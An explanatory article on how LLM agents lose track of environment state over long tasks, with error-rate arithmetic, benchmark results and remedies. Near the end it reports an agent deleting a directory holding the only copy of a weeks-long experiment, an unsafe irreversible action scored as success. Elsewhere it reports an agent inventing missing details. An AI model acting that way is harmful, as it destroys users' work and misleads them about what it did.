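Suppose an agent updates its record of the state correctly with probability 0.99 at each step, its errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. After n updates the record is right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.134 after 200 updates. For that probability to be 0.9 instead, the agent could make only about one error per 1,900 updates.

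If an agent checks the actual state at regular intervals and each check fully corrects its record, the record is least reliable just before a check.

| Looks again | Lowest chance that the record is right | Updates, out of 200, after which it is right on average |
|---|---|---|
| every 5 steps | 0.95 | 194 |
| every 10 steps | 0.90 | 189 |
| every 20 steps | 0.82 | 180 |
| every 50 steps | 0.61 | 156 |
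| never | 0.13 | 86 |

Over 200 steps, checking the actual state every 20 steps more than doubles the time that an agent's record is right. But checking limits how long errors last without preventing them, so the agent still has about an 85% chance of acting on a wrong record at least once. Whether that is tolerable or dangerous depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that only the agent's own errors matter. If something outside the agent's view changes the state at 1% of steps, an agent that perfectly tracks everything it reads will still be right about the state only 13% of the time after 200 steps. However well it reads, the agent has to check the state again to catch these changes.

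Looks can be wrong too. If each look gives the right state only 95% of the time, the lowest value for a 20-step interval drops from 0.82 to 0.78. An overwrite can also erase an error without a look.

The assumption that errors are independent holds up least well. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run and, for software engineering and computer use, checked a label for every step. A step counted as wrong if it was a bad decision given the evidence available and took the run away from any path to a solution.

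| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors therefore come in clusters, and a run that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Clustering also makes flawless runs more common than they would be if errors were independent and the overall error rate were the same. If each step depended only on the one before, about 43% of 28-step software runs would contain no wrong step, compared with 25% if errors were independent.

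Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error leads to the next. That probably explains part of the clustering, but some tasks are too hard for some agents, and those runs would be full of errors even if no mistake caused another. Pooling easy and hard runs is therefore enough to produce clusters of errors.

Wang and colleagues found another departure from the simple model when they made tasks longer in stages, by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The success rate held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate cannot produce this curve, because 0.99ⁿ falls fastest at the beginning. Either the error rate rises as a task gets longer, or longer tasks are harder in some other way, such as needing a more elaborate plan.

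### How often a wrong belief is to blame

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a mistake went on to fail the task 69.5% of the time. In 38.5% of cases, they never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing visibly broke, they caught the mistake on their own in only about one run in seven.

The most common mistakes were bad actions, such as invalid commands, but two-thirds of these resulted from earlier faults. Mistakes in reasoning, memory and assumptions about tools were much more often new faults, at about 70% to 75% in each group. The researchers describe these as false beliefs and faulty assumptions that carry over into the rest of the run.

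State-tracking errors may not account for most failures. The most common single mistake was choosing a strategy that could not solve the task, which an agent can do even when it knows the state. Two automatic judges sorted the mistakes and agreed poorly on the finest categories, so a separate figure for false beliefs would not be very reliable.

Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions, but they count undetected changes in the environment, along with bad planning, in the other 72.5%. Wrong beliefs about the current state are clearly a common cause of failure, though neither study shows how common they are.

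### Longer logs and larger environments

Two benchmarks from early 2026 test how agents perform as their work gets longer. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is built on a guessing game. The environment secretly picks one item from a large set, and after each guess it returns a comparison of each attribute of the guess with that of the hidden item. A search tool lists the items with given attributes. To win, the player has to combine all the clues so far.

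In AgentLongBench, a program plays a game and records a log of 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and a language model answers questions about the log. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can read an agent's history, not whether it can act. The items in the game are either Pokémon, which models know from training, or unfamiliar codes such as "Item_84". When asked which item fitted all the clues, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% right on shorter logs with Pokémon, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. Some of the apparent state tracking was probably familiarity with Pokémon.

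Scores also fell with length. GPT-4.1 scored below 30 at a million tokens, although Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 at two million. To explain differences at a fixed length, Fang and colleagues measured how many tokens a model must cover to collect the evidence for one question. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on logs of 128,000 tokens. In the short format, the search tool returns only the items that match every attribute, so the log has hundreds of rounds. In the long format, it returns a full list for each attribute, so the log has far fewer rounds.

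| Format | Question is about | Tokens to cover | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists | replies to guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short lists | replies to guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short lists | search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long lists | search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the evidence spreads out, even though the logs are equally long. Four data points from one model are limited evidence, and the formats also differ in their number of rounds. Still, a log's total length seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to use.

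*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents that actually take actions, on 15 tasks such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The agents work with local copies of services like Google Calendar and BigQuery, and a script checks the final state of the environment. The instructions stay the same while the environment grows, so that reading all the relevant information takes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. There are 75 test cases at each size.

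| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

This decline has several causes. A larger environment contains more courses, products or emails, so the agent has more to do as well as more to read, as in LEAPS. Claude and DeepSeek could take in only 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, respectively, and the test cut off the oldest text when the input exceeded those limits.

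The failures Zeng and colleagues describe also differ in kind. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. It never had the full state but acted as though it did, and looking again would help only if it knew there was more to see. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46, losing a fact it had.

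### Corrections and late details

Users change their minds, correct themselves and mention important details late. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested the effect of corrections with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two environments, the model must work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and, after each clue, list every rule that is still possible. The candidates might be that the numbers ascend, that their sum is above 10, or that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

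| Clue | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 fits the rule | all three |
| −1, 7, 8 fits the rule | ascending, sum above 10 |
| 3, 8, 1 does not fit | ascending |
| Correction: 3, 8, 1 does fit | sum above 10 |

The correction brings back a rule that the model had eliminated. A system that stored only the surviving rules could not recover it, because it would have discarded the clues. Here, incremental tracking can do worse than rereading the text, unless the system also keeps the clues.

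BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure: the model changes its list when a new clue adds nothing, fails to change it after a correction, or changes it because of irrelevant text. In a pilot with 135 examples containing irrelevant text, GPT-5.2 made errors on 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7%. The full test used two smaller models, and the table gives failure rates on the number rules for the better one, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

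| Version of the model | Changed without reason | Missed a correction | Misled by irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Told how to track the evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on number rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on the other environment, circuit faults | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

These rates overstate how often the model fails on a single attempt, because an item counts as failed if any of three attempts is wrong. If attempts were independent, a 47% rate would correspond to about 19% per attempt. Comparing the rows is more informative. Instructions didn't help, but training with a reward for the right list helped a great deal, and some of the improvement carried over to a different kind of problem.

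Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when details arrive late. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last message adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answered "three hours" before that message has to change its answer to five.

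Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged about 90% when models got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces over several messages. The average relative drop was 39%. When the pieces came as a list in a single message, models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models' best attempts at each task got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

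Nothing in these conversations became false, and every message was still in the context. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. Their own record of the situation misled them, much as an outdated summary misleads an agent.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame models' failures in these conversations on a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, support the claim that models have the ability. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, without a stronger model as a teacher, to respond to instructions given in pieces as they did to whole ones. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

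### What the remedies gain

Researchers have measured remedies on different tasks and scales, so most of the figures below are not directly comparable. All the LOCA-bench results are for environments of 128,000 tokens.

| Remedy | Tested on | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written record of time, space, people, causes and intentions | logical reasoning | +23.3 and +15.9 points |
| Record of the current state with consistency checks | four agent benchmarks | up to 22.7% and 37.9% better than the best rival on two of them |
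| Summarising old text | LOCA-bench, three models | −2.7 to +2.7 points |
| Memory files the agent can read and edit | LOCA-bench, three models | −2.7 to +9.4 points |
| Running code that calls the tools | LOCA-bench, four models | +6.0 to +15.3 points |
| Repeating all the user's details every turn | conversations, two models | +6.2 and +11.4 points |

The written record in the first row comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Context via Situation Working Memory for Logical Reasoning with LLMs*. Their method, SituW, is the most direct use of situation model theory so far. It breaks a text down along the five dimensions of the event-indexing model and has the language model reason from that record as it changes. SituW produced large gains, but these were on logic problems, and an agent's environment can change without producing any text to break down.

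Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tested an explicit record on agents. They start from the standard theory of acting with incomplete information, in which an agent should keep a belief state:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

An agent's belief state gives the probability that the world is now in each state s, given the history h up to step t. If the agent has these probabilities right, it needs nothing else from the history to choose well. A language model can't calculate them for a real environment, so Luo and colleagues have it write down the relevant objects, their conditions and relations, and what it still has to find out and achieve.

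After each action, a second component checks the changes for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the latest observation. The entries keep supporting evidence where there is any, which a correction like the one in BeliefTrack requires. The system also detects when the agent is repeating itself or getting nowhere and restricts its next action. It scored higher overall than every method it was compared with on all four benchmarks, with each of three language models. Luo and colleagues also found that the checks and the recovery step mattered, in addition to the record itself.

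LOCA-bench tested the remedies on the same tasks, and running code was the most reliable. The agent writes a program that calls the tools, goes through every page of results and returns only the outcome, so the thousands of lines the program reads never enter the context. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3%, or eight more tasks out of 75. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and 49.3% with Anthropic's. The method works only if someone can give an exact rule for updating the state, which is easy for stock levels and hard for what a customer wants.

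External memory has a weaker record. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 21.3% to 30.7% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%, a difference of two tasks. On AgentLongBench, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did better alone at most lengths than with any of the four retrieval and memory systems that Fang and colleagues added. Every clue in the benchmark's game matters, so any system that leaves some out will fail. In ScrambleToolBench, with memory, Qwen 3.6's use of outdated commands fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76.

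Adding software around a model can also make it a worse agent. Claude Opus 4.5's score on LOCA-bench dropped from 34.0% to 26.7% when it ran inside Anthropic's agent software. The model started helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, used up its context on their useless reports and invented some of the missing details.

Evidence that rechecking helps agents is still limited. *EnvOS* (2026) cites an experiment on 100 browser tasks with changing pages, in which giving agents more to observe between steps raised scores by 17 to 48 points. However, the tasks were designed to require this extra observation. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes software that prompts or forces agents to recheck. If a file changes after an agent has read it, the software either adds an alert to the next tool result or blocks the agent's answer until the agent has seen the change.

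### When looking again is enough

One could argue that agents need very little internal tracking. A programmer doesn't memorise a file before editing it, because they can open it whenever they need to. Similarly, an agent that checks its surroundings often enough can work with a poor memory, and the environment is a more reliable record than any notes it could write.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the quality of the feedback mattered more than whether agents noticed their mistakes. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. In computer use, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because the environment gave them less to check a fix against.

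The argument is weaker when looking takes time and the world keeps changing. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters had to click on a balloon drifting at 2 pixels a second. Its original click succeeded every time, but when it looked and thought again, the balloon had moved and it failed every time. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, looking again succeeded 99% of the time. An agent can also look too early. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent mistakes a half-loaded page for the profile it asked for and acts on someone else's profile.

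Some of what an agent must track isn't in its environment. If the software has cut the message in which the user ruled out an option, the agent can't use a tool to find out what that option was. It also can't look up why it chose one plan over another, or whether it took an action that left no record.

An agent also has to decide when to look, and that depends on how likely its record is to be wrong. *When Nothing Announces the Change* treats this as a choice between trusting the record, checking it and solving the problem afresh. In the simplest case, checking pays when

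p × L > c

where p is the chance that the record is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong record and c is the cost of a look. With the 1% error rate used earlier, p is 1 − 0.99ᵏ after k steps. If a mistake costs five times as much as a look, the agent should look after about 23 steps. If it costs a thousand times as much, the agent should look before every action that could cause it. A fixed schedule is therefore wasteful for harmless steps and too lax for irreversible ones.

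Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of them, the agent had acknowledged no risk, so a rule that depends on the agent's estimate of the loss would not have triggered a check. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which contained the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The software scored the task as solved. Listing the directory first would have shown the agent the files, but probably not that they were the only copy.
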